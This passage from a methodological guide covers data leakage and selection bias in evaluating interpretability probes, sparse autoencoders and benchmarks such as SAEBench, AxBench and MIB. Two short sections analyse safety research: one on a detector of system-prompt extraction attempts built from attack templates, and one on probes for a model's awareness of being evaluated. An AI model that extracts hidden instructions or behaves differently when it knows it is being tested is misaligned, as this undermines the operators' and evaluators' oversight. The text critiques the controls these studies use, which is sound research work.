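In the protocol above, only 60 people contribute to the final score. Nested grouped cross-validation tests on all 300, at the cost of many more fits. Suppose the researchers want to compare 32 layers, and at each layer a probe on the best 1, 16 or 128 latents. That makes 96 candidates. The algorithm is as follows:

1. Divide the 300 people into five outer folds of 60.
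2. Set one outer fold aside, and divide the other 240 people into four inner folds of 60.
3. For each candidate and each inner fold, use the other 180 people to fit the basis, choose the latents and train the probe. Then compute its AUROC on the 60 people in the inner fold.
4. Average each candidate's four AUROCs and choose the candidate with the highest average.
5. Using that candidate's layer and number of latents, fit the basis, choose the latents and train the probe again on all 240 people.
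6. Compute the AUROC of this probe on the outer fold, once.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for the other four outer folds, and average the five AUROCs.

Computing the basis or choosing the latents before step 1 would bring back the leakage that nesting is meant to prevent. If the researchers did either between steps 2 and 3, using all 240 people, the final score would still not be inflated. But the inner scores would be, and more so for some candidates than for others, so the researchers might choose a worse candidate.

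Baygin and colleagues give the number of fits as K₀(K₁|Λ| + 1) for K₀ outer folds, K₁ inner folds and |Λ| candidates. Here that is 5 × (4 × 96 + 1) = 1,925. Each fit is a quick regression because the activations are already stored. Training SAEs inside the loop would be much slower and would require 645 of them: one per layer for each inner training set, plus one for each final fit. In practice, researchers would use SAEs trained on other text and choose only the latents inside the loop.

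The average over the outer folds can be written as

S = (1/5) · Σⱼ AUROC(P(D₋ⱼ), Dⱼ)

where Dⱼ is outer fold *j*, D₋ⱼ is the rest of the data, and P is the whole procedure that turns a dataset into a probe. *S* therefore estimates how well the procedure does, on average, when it has 240 people to learn from. It isn't the score of any single probe. The five rounds produce five probes, possibly at five different layers, so *S* doesn't support a claim such as "layer 14 represents truth with an AUROC of 0.80". The researchers should list the five choices next to the average. If they are layers 13, 14, 14, 14 and 15, the procedure is stable. If they are scattered across the network, the data don't determine where truth is easiest to read.

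If errors in the five folds were independent, the standard error of *S* would be about 0.013, less than half that of the single test set. The errors aren't fully independent, because any two outer training sets share 180 of their 240 people. Baygin and colleagues therefore warn against treating the spread between folds as an uncertainty interval. The researchers should also compute the AUROC within each fold before averaging. Pooling all the scores first would compare true statements scored by one probe with false statements scored by another, and the two probes may use different scales.

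To get one probe they can use, the researchers run steps 2 to 5 on all 300 people. They can't test this final probe because no unused people remain. They can report that the procedure had an average AUROC of *S* when trained on 240 people, and that the final probe came from the same procedure with 300. They can reasonably expect the final probe to do about as well or slightly better, but they are inferring this from the procedure's results. The inference is less secure when the choices vary between folds. The final probe also has no threshold unless the researchers kept some people out of the refit for calibration.

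In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took activations from a model's written reasoning and inserted them, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer directly. They then used a probe to predict from each activation whether the direct answer would be correct. Because activations from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, they kept all activations from the same question in the same fold during five-fold cross-validation. The average AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B.

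They then refitted each task's probe on all of its questions and tested it only on the other 24 tasks. The refitted probes scored above chance on 587 of the 600 pairs of tasks, with an average AUROC of 0.71 between tasks of the same reasoning type and 0.65 between different types. The 0.84 came from probes trained on four-fifths of the questions. They reported results for the middle of three stored layers and put the results for all three in an appendix, so they didn't need an inner loop to choose a layer.

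Baygin and colleagues point out that nesting adds little when researchers specify the whole model in advance and evaluate it once on a large enough untouched test set. With 3,000 people instead of 300, the simple protocol would be precise enough and would produce a single tested probe.

### How three benchmarks assign their data

A public benchmark fixes some of these data splits and leaves others to each user. Three benchmarks for interpretability methods differ in which splits they fix.

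*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a suite of tests for comparing SAEs. One of them, sparse probing, measures how well a few latents can identify a concept such as a person's profession or the language of a text. It has 35 yes/no tasks from five datasets, with 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples per task. For each task, the benchmark averages the latents over a text's tokens, keeps the one, two or five latents whose averages differ most between the classes, and trains a logistic regression on them. The benchmark's SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens of the Pile, so the basis set is separate from the probing data by design. The separation may be incomplete, though, because both the Pile and the probing tasks include text from GitHub and the European Parliament.

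The description of sparse probing doesn't specify whether the latents are chosen on the training examples alone, though the description of another metric in the suite specifies that they are. Choosing them on all the examples would make little difference here. With 65,000 latents of pure noise and balanced classes, choosing the best one on all 5,000 examples would give an apparent AUROC of about 0.54 on the test examples. If some latents carried a real signal, the selection would inflate the score less.

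Selection is a greater concern, because sparse probing has no validation set for comparing SAEs. Someone who trains 20 SAEs and keeps the one with the highest score has used the test examples to choose it. Karvonen and colleagues made one such choice when they decided to average over tokens because it gave slightly higher accuracy than taking the maximum. That choice applies to every SAE, so it can't favour one user's entry over another's.

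*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) covers two tasks, detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to write about it. It includes 500 concepts, each with 144 training examples and about 72 evaluation examples. For detection, the test set is separate from the training set and deliberately harder, because it includes hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. The average AUROC was 0.940 for a linear probe and 0.695 for the SAE latent that originally supplied the concept. When Wu and colleagues instead used the training examples to choose the best latent, the SAE average rose to 0.917.

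They also report F1 and say they chose the threshold that maximises it, but they don't mention separate data for this. If they used the evaluation examples, the F1 scores are somewhat too high for every method. This would distort the comparison between methods less than the scores themselves.

For steering, the benchmark separates selection from testing. Most steering methods add a direction to the activations, and the result depends on the strength of the addition. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on ten instructions per concept, such as a request for advice. A language model rated each response for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and these ratings were combined into an overall score from 0 to 2. Wu and colleagues used five of the instructions to choose the strength for each method and concept, and the other five to measure the result.

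Without this division, luck could have raised the steering methods' scores substantially. Suppose the scores of individual responses have a standard deviation of 0.5, four of the 14 strengths work equally well, and their errors have a correlation of 0.75. By the earlier formula for selection optimism, scoring the chosen strength on the same five instructions used to choose it would add about 0.12 to the average. Averaging over 500 concepts wouldn't reduce this, because the strength is chosen separately for each concept and luck inflates the score each time. By comparison, steering with SAEs scored only 0.165 on average. Prompting, which scored highest at 0.894, has no strength to tune, so it would have gained nothing.

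Five instructions are still few for choosing among 14 strengths, so a method may often be tested at a poor one. For their steering experiments in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) used 200 instructions to choose the strength and 800 others to measure the result. With 500 concepts, researchers could also choose each concept's strength using the results on the other 499. A concept's own results would then have no effect on its strength, so the choice couldn't inflate its score, at least if the concepts are independent. Even choosing one strength using all 500 concepts would inflate the scores very little, because each concept contributes only 1/500 of the average used to make the choice. The risk of inflation is much greater when settings are chosen separately for each concept from its own results.

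AxBench's concepts are public, and its users design their own methods. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) proposed discarding latents that have little effect on the words a model produces, and compared four cutoffs on these concepts. At one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the strictest cutoff scored 0.546, the others 0.325 to 0.373, and no filtering 0.293. The strictest cutoff also did best at a second layer, so the ranking is unlikely to be luck. However, the headline result of 0.546 is slightly optimistic because it is the highest of the four scores.

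Two other differences probably matter more. The unfiltered score was already 0.293, well above the 0.191 that Wu and colleagues reported for SAEs at that layer, so part of the improvement came from something other than the filter. Each AxBench concept also belongs to a particular latent, so discarding latents probably removes concepts from the average and leaves the ones that are easier to steer.

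Some later studies hold out whole concepts. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) reports one score for concepts seen in training and another for concepts never seen, both with new prompts. *Steerable by Design* (2026) keeps 100 concepts out of every stage of training, including the training of the component that processes the concept's description. However, it pairs each concept with the same ten instructions, so the 1,000 responses at a given steering strength cover only ten different requests.

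Held-out concepts also lose their value if researchers keep using them during development. *DIAL* (2026) uses held-out concepts from another paper to measure the effect of removing parts of its method. Removing one part of the training lowered the score from 1.408 to 1.039, which is too large a drop to be explained by selection. Smaller differences would be harder to interpret if the same concepts had also guided the design.

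The third benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods for finding the parts of a network that perform a task, and methods for finding a basis in which changing a few coordinates changes one concept. Users find the parts or the basis on a training set and tune their methods on a validation set. They can check their progress on a public test set, but the official ranking uses a private one.

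Users enter by uploading their finished circuits or basis, which the organisers' software evaluates. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that ran this way, in which all circuit-finding results were computed on the private sets. The sets differ greatly in size. One task has 10,000 training examples and 1,000 in each test set, while a multiple-choice task has 110 for training and 50 in each test set.

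| Job | SAEBench, sparse probing | AxBench | MIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | SAE trained on other text | SAE trained on other text, or raw activations | Users fit it on the training set |
| Training | 4,000 examples per task | 144 examples per concept | Training set |
| Selection | Left to users | Five instructions for steering strength; the rest left to users | Validation set |
| Calibration | No separate set | No separate set named for the F1 threshold | Not needed for circuits, which are scored at many sizes |
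| Test | 1,000 public examples per task | About 72 public examples and five instructions per concept | One public and one private set per task |

For one MIB task, the private set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test sets, so it tests methods on new groups as well as on secret data. If a method does worse on the private set than on the public test set, the cause could be overuse of the public test set or difficulty with the new names and objects, and you can't tell which from the two scores alone.

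### How a public test set wears out

A test set gives an unbiased score for the first frozen procedure tested on it, but not reliably for later procedures designed using earlier scores, even if each researcher tests only once. If 50 papers each try a few variants on the same benchmark and report the best, the leading score is the highest of hundreds of results. Mueller and colleagues also note that studying the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions", so they included two tasks that interpretability researchers had rarely or never studied.

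How quickly a set wears out depends on what people do with the scores. Picking the best of many attempts causes only slow inflation, while combining attempts that scored well inflates results much faster. As an extreme example, suppose someone submits *K* lists of random guesses for a balanced test set of *n* statements and learns the accuracy of each list. The best list has an expected accuracy of about

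0.5 + m(K) · 0.5/√n

where m(K) is the expected maximum of *K* standard normal draws, as before. The person could instead reverse every list that scored below 50% and take a majority vote over all the lists. Each list then agrees with the test labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. Its accuracy on the test set is about

Φ(√(2K/(πn)))

For the 240 test statements in the running example, the formulas give these results:

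| Lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote | Accuracy on new statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 56% | 50% |
| 100 | 58% | 70% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 95% | 50% |

Researchers do something similar unintentionally when they build each new method from components that earlier papers kept because they improved a benchmark score. Real components often bring real improvements, so actual inflation should be much lower than in the last rows of the table. Measuring it would require running the published methods on new tasks built in the same way as the benchmark's.

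A private test set prevents some of these problems. Nobody can train on its examples, inspect individual errors or write rules to fix them, and the examples are less likely to end up in the training data of a future language model. But secrecy doesn't stop the majority vote, which uses only the overall scores. Limiting the number of submissions limits the vote's gain, because it limits *K*. With ten submissions, even the vote gains only about six percentage points on 240 examples. Larger test sets also help, since both formulas depend on *n*. Scores on a private set of 50 questions become unreliable after far fewer submissions than scores on a set of 1,000.

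Researchers using a public benchmark can hold out some of its datasets themselves. For example, a team developing a new kind of SAE could divide the datasets into two groups, make all its design decisions on one, and report results on the other. Related datasets, such as several drawn from the same collection of reviews, would have to go in the same group. This doesn't remove the influence of earlier papers that used all the datasets, but it keeps the team from tuning its design to the datasets it reports on.

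### Noise between reruns of an SAE benchmark

Choosing an SAE by benchmark score is even riskier if the score varies between runs on the same SAE. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of SAEBench's evaluations. He first ran each one five times on the same SAE, which has 65,000 latents and was trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Only the random seed differed, so any variation was noise from the evaluation. He then used the standard deviation *s* of the five scores to calculate how far apart two SAEs must score in single runs for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. The threshold is 2.78 × √2 × s, or about 3.93s, where 2.78 comes from the t-distribution and allows for estimating *s* from only five runs.

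| Evaluation | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

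The version with a single latent, which Karvonen and colleagues emphasise, is about three times as noisy as the one with five. Someone who ran it once on each of 20 equally good SAEs and picked the highest scorer would overestimate that SAE's score by about 0.017 from this noise alone. The last two evaluations switch off selected latents and measure how the predictions of existing probes change. For targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score.

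Averaging over several runs reduces this noise, but not the variation from training the SAE. To measure both, Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design from three random seeds each and evaluated them at ten points during training. He could confidently distinguish differences between the variants from chance on only seven of 34 metrics, four of which measure how well the SAE reconstructs activations. On nine other metrics, including sparse probing with one latent, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds.

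Chance alone would produce roughly this result. If four variants are equally good, three seeds will have three different winners with probability 3/4 × 2/4 = 37.5%, so we would expect about ten such cases among 27 uninformative metrics. The variants may still differ in quality, but if a researcher had trained each one once and picked the highest score, the choice would have depended mostly on the seed.

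Chanin also found that two of the evaluations, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, can rank worse SAEs above better ones, a problem that neither more runs nor a better split would fix. With 500 latents switched off, scores on both evaluations fell as the SAEs were trained for longer. He then built artificial activations from known features, which let him construct a perfect SAE for them. With ten latents switched off, the perfect SAE scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. He recommends that researchers stop using both evaluations.

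The most reliable evaluation was the version of sparse probing based on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. Chanin points out that it differs from the original version by averaging over many more datasets and by choosing the penalty on the probe's weights by cross-validation. But it still had trouble separating variants of the same SAE design. The rankings from different metrics had an average correlation of 0.44 when he compared SAEs that differed a lot, but only 0.08 for the four similar variants. A team could therefore find support for almost any new variant by reporting whichever metric favours it.

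## Checks that reveal leakage

Researchers don't always report which examples they used for each step, and they can wrongly believe their split is clean, for instance because one person has two identifiers. Anyone with the activations and the code can test for leakage directly, usually just by rerunning the analysis with different labels or a different split. Each check reveals only some leaks, so passing one doesn't make the others unnecessary.

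### Shuffling the labels

The researchers reassign the existing labels to the examples at random, then repeat every step that uses labels, including the choice of latents, layer and penalty. They do this a few hundred times. Because shuffled labels have no relation to the activations, a clean procedure should have an average AUROC of 0.5. A higher average means that test labels influenced an earlier step. The shuffled scores also give a p-value for the real one:

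p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real score) / (1 + number of shuffles)

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, used this check on a probe that predicts how Llama 3.3 70B will respond to a request. The model asked a clarifying question for 42 of 100 prompts and gave a substantive answer for the other 58. The probe uses the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the response begins. Jalal-Kamali measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, using five-fold cross-validation and choosing the penalty in an inner loop. He repeated the whole procedure on 200 sets of shuffled labels at each of 20 layers.

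Balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0 and between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 onward, peaking at 0.866. From layer 16 onward, the real score exceeded all 200 shuffled scores, which gives the lowest p-value possible with 200 shuffles, 1/201 or about 0.005.

Comparing each layer with its own shuffles doesn't correct for reporting the best of 20 layers. To correct for that, he could have tested each set of shuffled labels at all 20 layers and kept the highest score. That maximum would average about 0.6 by chance, so the evidence for a signal still holds. The peak score may still be about 0.03 too high, by the earlier formula for selection optimism, if the 11 layers from 36 onward are equally good and their errors have a correlation of 0.75.

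The check fails if the researchers shuffle the labels only after choosing the layer. Suppose the activations contain no information about truth, and the researchers pick the best of 32 layers by its AUROC on 100 true and 100 false test statements. When scores are unrelated to the labels, the variance of an AUROC is

(n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 · n₊ · n₋)

for n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, so the standard error is 0.041. With a correlation of 0.75 between the layers' errors, the best layer averages 0.54. Repeating the whole search on shuffled labels also gives an average of 0.54, which exposes the problem. If the researchers keep the chosen layer and shuffle the labels for that layer alone, the average is 0.50 and the check looks clean. The real score will then appear significant at the 5% level about 25% of the time, although there is no signal.

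Subtracting the excess of 0.04 from the real score would overcorrect it, because real differences between layers make selection optimism smaller for that score than in the shuffled runs.

Another version of the check replaces the activations with random vectors. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) did this hundreds of times with their full pipeline, which trains probes to identify which of two demographic groups a sentence mentions. The average AUROC was within 0.007 of 0.5, the chance level. But the scores varied 1.17 to 1.31 times as much as the variance formula implies, because the probes for different folds share training examples. A test designed to give false positives 5% of the time gave them 7% to 11% of the time, and treating five re-splits of the same data as independent raised the rate to between 22% and 37%. Hai and Li therefore multiplied the standard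 error by 1.4. Comparing a probe's score directly with the shuffled scores avoids relying on the formula.

Shuffling labels cannot reveal that researchers fitted a basis to test activations without using labels. The basis depends only on the activations, so it is the same in every shuffle. The shuffled test labels are still random with respect to the transformed activations, so the expected AUROC is 0.5 whether or not the basis set included test examples. In the earlier whitening example, the AUROC is 0.5 with both real and shuffled labels.

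### Random labels for whole groups

Shuffling single examples also hides leakage between siblings. Consider a probe that uses the difference between the class means, with *n* training examples per class. A test example has *q* siblings in the training set, and the centred activations of two siblings have an inner product of *v*. If the labels of two siblings have correlation ρ, the siblings widen the gap between the average scores of positive and negative test examples by

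2qvρ / n

Shuffling labels across all 1,200 statements reduces ρ to about −0.001. The gap then disappears, however similar the siblings are, and the AUROC averages 0.5 even if a row split has put siblings in both the training and test sets.

To expose the leak, the researchers give each person a random label and use it for all four statements about that person. This makes ρ equal to 1, as in the earlier example where the label was whether the person is still alive. A row split therefore raises the AUROC, while a split by person leaves it at 0.5 on average.

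| New labels | Correlation between siblings | AUROC, row split | AUROC, split by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled across all statements | −0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One random label per person | 1 | Above 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shuffled within each person | −1/3 | Below 0.5 | 0.5 |

A score above 0.5 with one label per person shows that siblings fall on both sides of the split and that the probe can use them. It doesn't show how they affect the real result, because truth labels are balanced within each person. Shuffling labels within each person keeps that balance but removes all information about truth. After this shuffle, a probe that only recalls each person's labels would still have the AUROC of 0.09 from the earlier example.

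The researchers should average over many random assignments. If all statements about a person get the same score, one assignment with 60 test people has a standard error of about 0.075, and averaging over 100 assignments reduces it to about 0.008. The check covers only the groups the researchers know about. If Marie Curie is listed under two identifiers, each gets its own random label, and the two labels differ half the time. Assigning labels by something broader, such as the sentence template, can reveal links that the person identifiers don't capture.

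Probe researchers have used labels of this kind since Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), but to measure memorisation rather than to detect leakage. In a control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label, such as an arbitrary part of speech, and keeps it wherever it occurs. Because the labels are random, a probe can do well only by memorising the labels of words it saw in training. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The same words appear in the training and test text by design, so high control accuracy is a sign that the probe can memorise. If the test words were kept out of the training text entirely, the same labels would instead check the split for leakage.

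In *The Model's Tell*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) drew a stronger conclusion from random labels than their method supports. Their detector identifies user messages that try to make a language model reveal hidden text, such as the instructions in its system prompt. It appends a sentence like "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt" and feeds the probability of each token in that sentence to a small neural network. For the system-prompt task, they combined 212 system prompts with 83 attack templates or with ordinary questions. The standard test set draws on the same system prompts and attack templates as the training set.

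They shuffled the labels sample by sample and retrained the network. The AUROCs were between 0.500 and 0.531, after they replaced any score *A* below 0.5 with 1 − *A*. They concluded that the scores with the original labels reflect neither memorised samples nor contamination in the evaluation. But after this shuffle, examples from the same template no longer share a label, so the AUROCs would be close to 0.5 whether or not the templates leaked.

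The network is also too small for the check to reveal much. It has fewer than 500 weights, while the system-prompt task had 12,787 training examples. A linear model with 500 weights would explain about 4% of the variance in that many random labels, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.61 on its own training data. So even if the training and test sets had overlapped completely, the score might not have been far above chance.

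Another experiment in the paper does show the effect of shared templates. One variant of the detector omits the appended sentence and uses the probabilities of the last 20 input tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B on the system-prompt task, its AUROC was 0.954 on the standard test set and 0.611 on attack templates absent from training. The variant scored higher than the main detector on the standard test set for four of eleven models, but lower on new templates for all eleven.

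The evidence for the main detector is good, because it scored at least 0.946 on held-out templates for every model. The random labels add almost nothing to that evidence. A more informative control would have given each attack template and each ordinary question its own random label.

### Grouped and random splits on the same data

Random group labels show whether siblings can affect a score. To measure how much they affect it, researchers can evaluate the same probe on the real labels with both a grouped split and a random split. Hai and Li propose using the gap between the two scores as a "cheap leakage meter".

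Hai and Li built their sentences from 340 contexts, such as a profession in a particular sentence frame. Each context appears with a member of each demographic group and in neutral sentences, which they labeled at random. They compared random folds with folds that kept all sentences from a context together, using two sizes of GPT-2 and four demographic attributes. When 30% of the sentences mentioned a group, the AUROC was at most 0.011 higher with random folds. For comparison, re-splitting the same data gave standard deviations of 0.006 to 0.015 for these models. Hai and Li attribute the small gap to their design, in which every context occurs with both groups, and warn that ordinary text lacks this protection.

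When every sentence mentioned a group, the AUROC gap between random and grouped folds was below 0.0001. This is weak evidence against leakage because the AUROC was already about 1 with grouped folds, so random folds could hardly raise it. Random group labels avoid this problem because the AUROC with a clean split is then 0.5.

For a fair comparison, both splits need the same number of training examples and the same rules for choosing settings. Researchers should average the scores over several random divisions. They should repeat the comparison for each method, because a more flexible probe may benefit more from siblings. A gap near zero can mislead if some siblings raise the score and others lower it by the same amount. The comparison also can't reveal a link that remains in the grouped split, such as a common source.

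### Similarity to the nearest training example

When no identifier shows which examples are related, researchers can find the training example most similar to each test example, then compare the probe's scores on test examples with high and low similarity. They can measure similarity by the word overlap between the texts or the cosine similarity of their centred activations. If scores are much higher for test examples with close neighbours, near-duplicates may be inflating the result. With balanced pairs, close neighbours may lower the score instead.

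Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *Refnd*, did this for 11,059 peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. They used vectors computed by a fixed protein language model to predict how strongly each peptide inhibits the bacterium *E. coli*. They measured similarity by sequence identity, roughly the share of matching amino acids, and performance by the correlation between predicted and measured potency. The table shows results for one random split.

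| Nearest training peptide | Test peptides | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 50% identical | 231 | 0.448 | 0.498 |
| At least 80% identical | 1,494 | 0.631 | 0.729 |

The paper's conclusion gives 0.42 and 0.77 for these two groups, which doesn't match any row of its table. Performance is much better near the training data by either set of numbers.

This difference alone doesn't prove leakage, because peptides with no close relatives may be harder to predict for other reasons, such as unusual chemistry. Their potencies may also vary less, which would lower the correlation even if the errors stayed the same size. For example, if the measured value equals the prediction plus independent error, a 38% smaller standard deviation in the predictions would lower the correlation from 0.631 to 0.448 with no change in the errors.

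To check whether similarity between training and test examples inflates a probe's score, researchers can delete every training example that is similar to a test example, retrain the probe, and score it on the same test examples. As a control, they repeat this after deleting the same number of training examples at random from the original set. If deleting the similar examples lowers the score much more than deleting random ones, the similar examples were inflating it.

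Lavertu and colleagues came close to this by comparing three kinds of split with equal numbers of training peptides. The linear model's average correlation was 0.599 with random splits, 0.553 with a standard clustering tool and 0.516 with their own method, which separates similar peptides more strictly. The neural network averaged 0.664, 0.575 and 0.505, so its lead over the linear model disappeared with the strictest split. This supports the leakage explanation, although the test peptides also differed between splits.

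Their method links peptides that are more than 50% identical, divides the network into tightly connected communities, and assigns each community to one set. It then deletes training peptides still linked to a test peptide. This works even when links connect nearly the whole dataset, but on average about a fifth of the peptides ended up in none of the sets. Lavertu and colleagues recommend choosing a similarity threshold that makes the test examples about as far from the training data as future inputs will be.

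Sorting by similarity misses cues that run through a whole source, because they help the probe equally with and without a close neighbour.

### Refitting the basis

Researchers can check whether test examples in the basis set changed a result by removing them and refitting the basis. For example, if they first fitted it to all 300 people, including 60 in the test set, they would refit it to the other 240, retrain the probe, and score the same 60 people again.

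The new basis also has a fifth less data, which may change the score by itself, so the researchers should fit a third basis that leaves out 60 people from outside the test set. If removing the test people changes the score much more than removing the others, the test examples were distorting it. The score can fall or rise. In the earlier noise example, choosing latents without the test examples lowers the AUROC from about 0.97 to 0.5. In the whitening example, refitting the basis could raise the score by revealing a signal that the original basis had hidden.

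This check reveals leakage through a basis, whether or not it was fitted with labels, but not leakage through siblings or layer selection. It is impractical when a published SAE would be too expensive to retrain. Researchers can then compare the SAE's scores with those from the raw coordinates, or from another SAE whose training text is known to exclude the test examples. Either alternative may differ in quality from the original SAE, so a difference in scores is harder to interpret than after a refit.

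### Embeddings and random directions

Two common controls compare the probe with something simpler. One, a form of the text-only baseline described earlier, trains the same probe on token embeddings, taken before the first layer. The embeddings should be averaged over the whole text, because if every prompt ends with the same formatting token, the last token's embedding is the same for every example and a probe trained on it can only score at chance.

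Jalal-Kamali's layer 0 isn't clearly a control of this kind, because he describes it as a decoder layer, where the last token's activations may already contain information from earlier tokens. As a different control, he trained the same kind of probe on activations from a 1B model that had not produced the responses. That probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.72, so the answer can be partly predicted from the prompts alone. The probe on the 70B model scored about 14 points higher. That gap may reflect the model's coming decision, but he acknowledges that a larger model may simply represent the prompts in more detail.

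A probe on embeddings can score low even when there is sibling leakage. Two paraphrases may share few words but have similar activations at deeper layers, so splitting the data by row could inflate only the deeper probe's score. The embedding probe can also score high without leakage, because words can be legitimate evidence for the label.

The other control replaces the probe's weights with a random direction. Any direction is as likely as its opposite, so random directions have an average AUROC of 0.5 even when the classes are far apart. Researchers should therefore compare the probe's score with the spread of scores from many random directions, each given the same choice of layers as the probe.

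*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* tests whether a probe's score for a prompt predicts how strongly a model's response suggests that it knows it is being tested, and compares the probe with a random direction. For Qwen3-32B, the probe's highest correlation at any layer was 0.188, while the random direction's was 0.134. In four of the six models, the random direction had the higher correlation. With 1,000 independent prompts and no relationship, the best of 64 layers would average only about 0.08, so random directions probably pick up real differences between prompts, and shuffling the labels would have given a lower baseline.

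The same paper also uses a random-direction control to argue that its probe's ability to separate evaluation prompts from ordinary ones is specific to evaluation awareness. The control can't establish that, because a probe that responded to style would also beat random directions. The ordinary prompts come from WildChat and the evaluation prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, so they differ in topic and style as well as purpose.

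Random directions are also a useful but weak control in experiments that change a model's behaviour. Jalal-Kamali fitted a direction on half of his prompts and removed it from the activations while the model answered the other half. The number of clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 out of 50, and from 23 to 5 when he swapped the halves. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23. But a random direction among 8,192 coordinates usually accounts for very little of the variation in activations, so removing it may change them much less than removing the fitted direction does. A direction computed in the same way from shuffled labels would be a stricter control. The experiment is evidence that the fitted direction affects behaviour, which can be true even if leakage has inflated the probe's accuracy.

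### Fresh data

The most thorough check is to collect new examples after freezing the basis, weights, layer and threshold. Researchers choose new people, write statements about them using the original procedure, and score the probe on them once. This score is free of selection optimism and sibling leakage. The check also accounts for influences that rerunning the code cannot reproduce, such as design ideas taken from earlier results on a public benchmark.

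The new score is often more informative than its difference from the old one. With 60 people in each test set and a true AUROC of 0.80, the difference has a standard error of about 0.04, so only a drop of about 0.08 or more would be clear. Even with unlimited new data, drops smaller than about 0.06 would be unclear because the old score is itself uncertain. A small change therefore doesn't show that the old evaluation was free of leakage, but the new score is trustworthy whether or not it was.

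A drop in accuracy doesn't prove leakage, because it can have other causes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for the image benchmark ImageNet by following the original process closely. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that did better on the old set also did better on the new one. They concluded that the drop came from slightly harder images, not from repeated use of the old test set.

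Researchers also need a second batch, from a different source, to test for cues that run through the original source. Keeping the two batches separate helps distinguish leakage from a change of source. If the score falls on the first batch, leakage is a likely cause. If it falls only on the second, the probe probably relied on something specific to the original source, or the new source is harder.

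The table shows which checks can reveal each leak, assuming that both kinds of relabelling repeat every step that uses labels.

| Leak | Shuffled labels | Random labels by group | Grouped vs random split | Nearest neighbours | Refitted basis | Embeddings or random directions | Fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents chosen with test labels | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
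| Basis fitted to test activations without labels | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Siblings in training and test sets | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they are similar | No | No | Yes, with new items |
| Layer or method chosen by test score | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Random directions, if they get the same choice | Yes |
| Threshold tuned on test labels | Yes, in accuracy | Yes, in accuracy | No | No | No | No | Yes |
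| Design shaped by earlier test results | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cue shared by a whole source | No | No | Only if whole sources are the groups | No | No | Embeddings, if the cue is in the words | Only from a new source |
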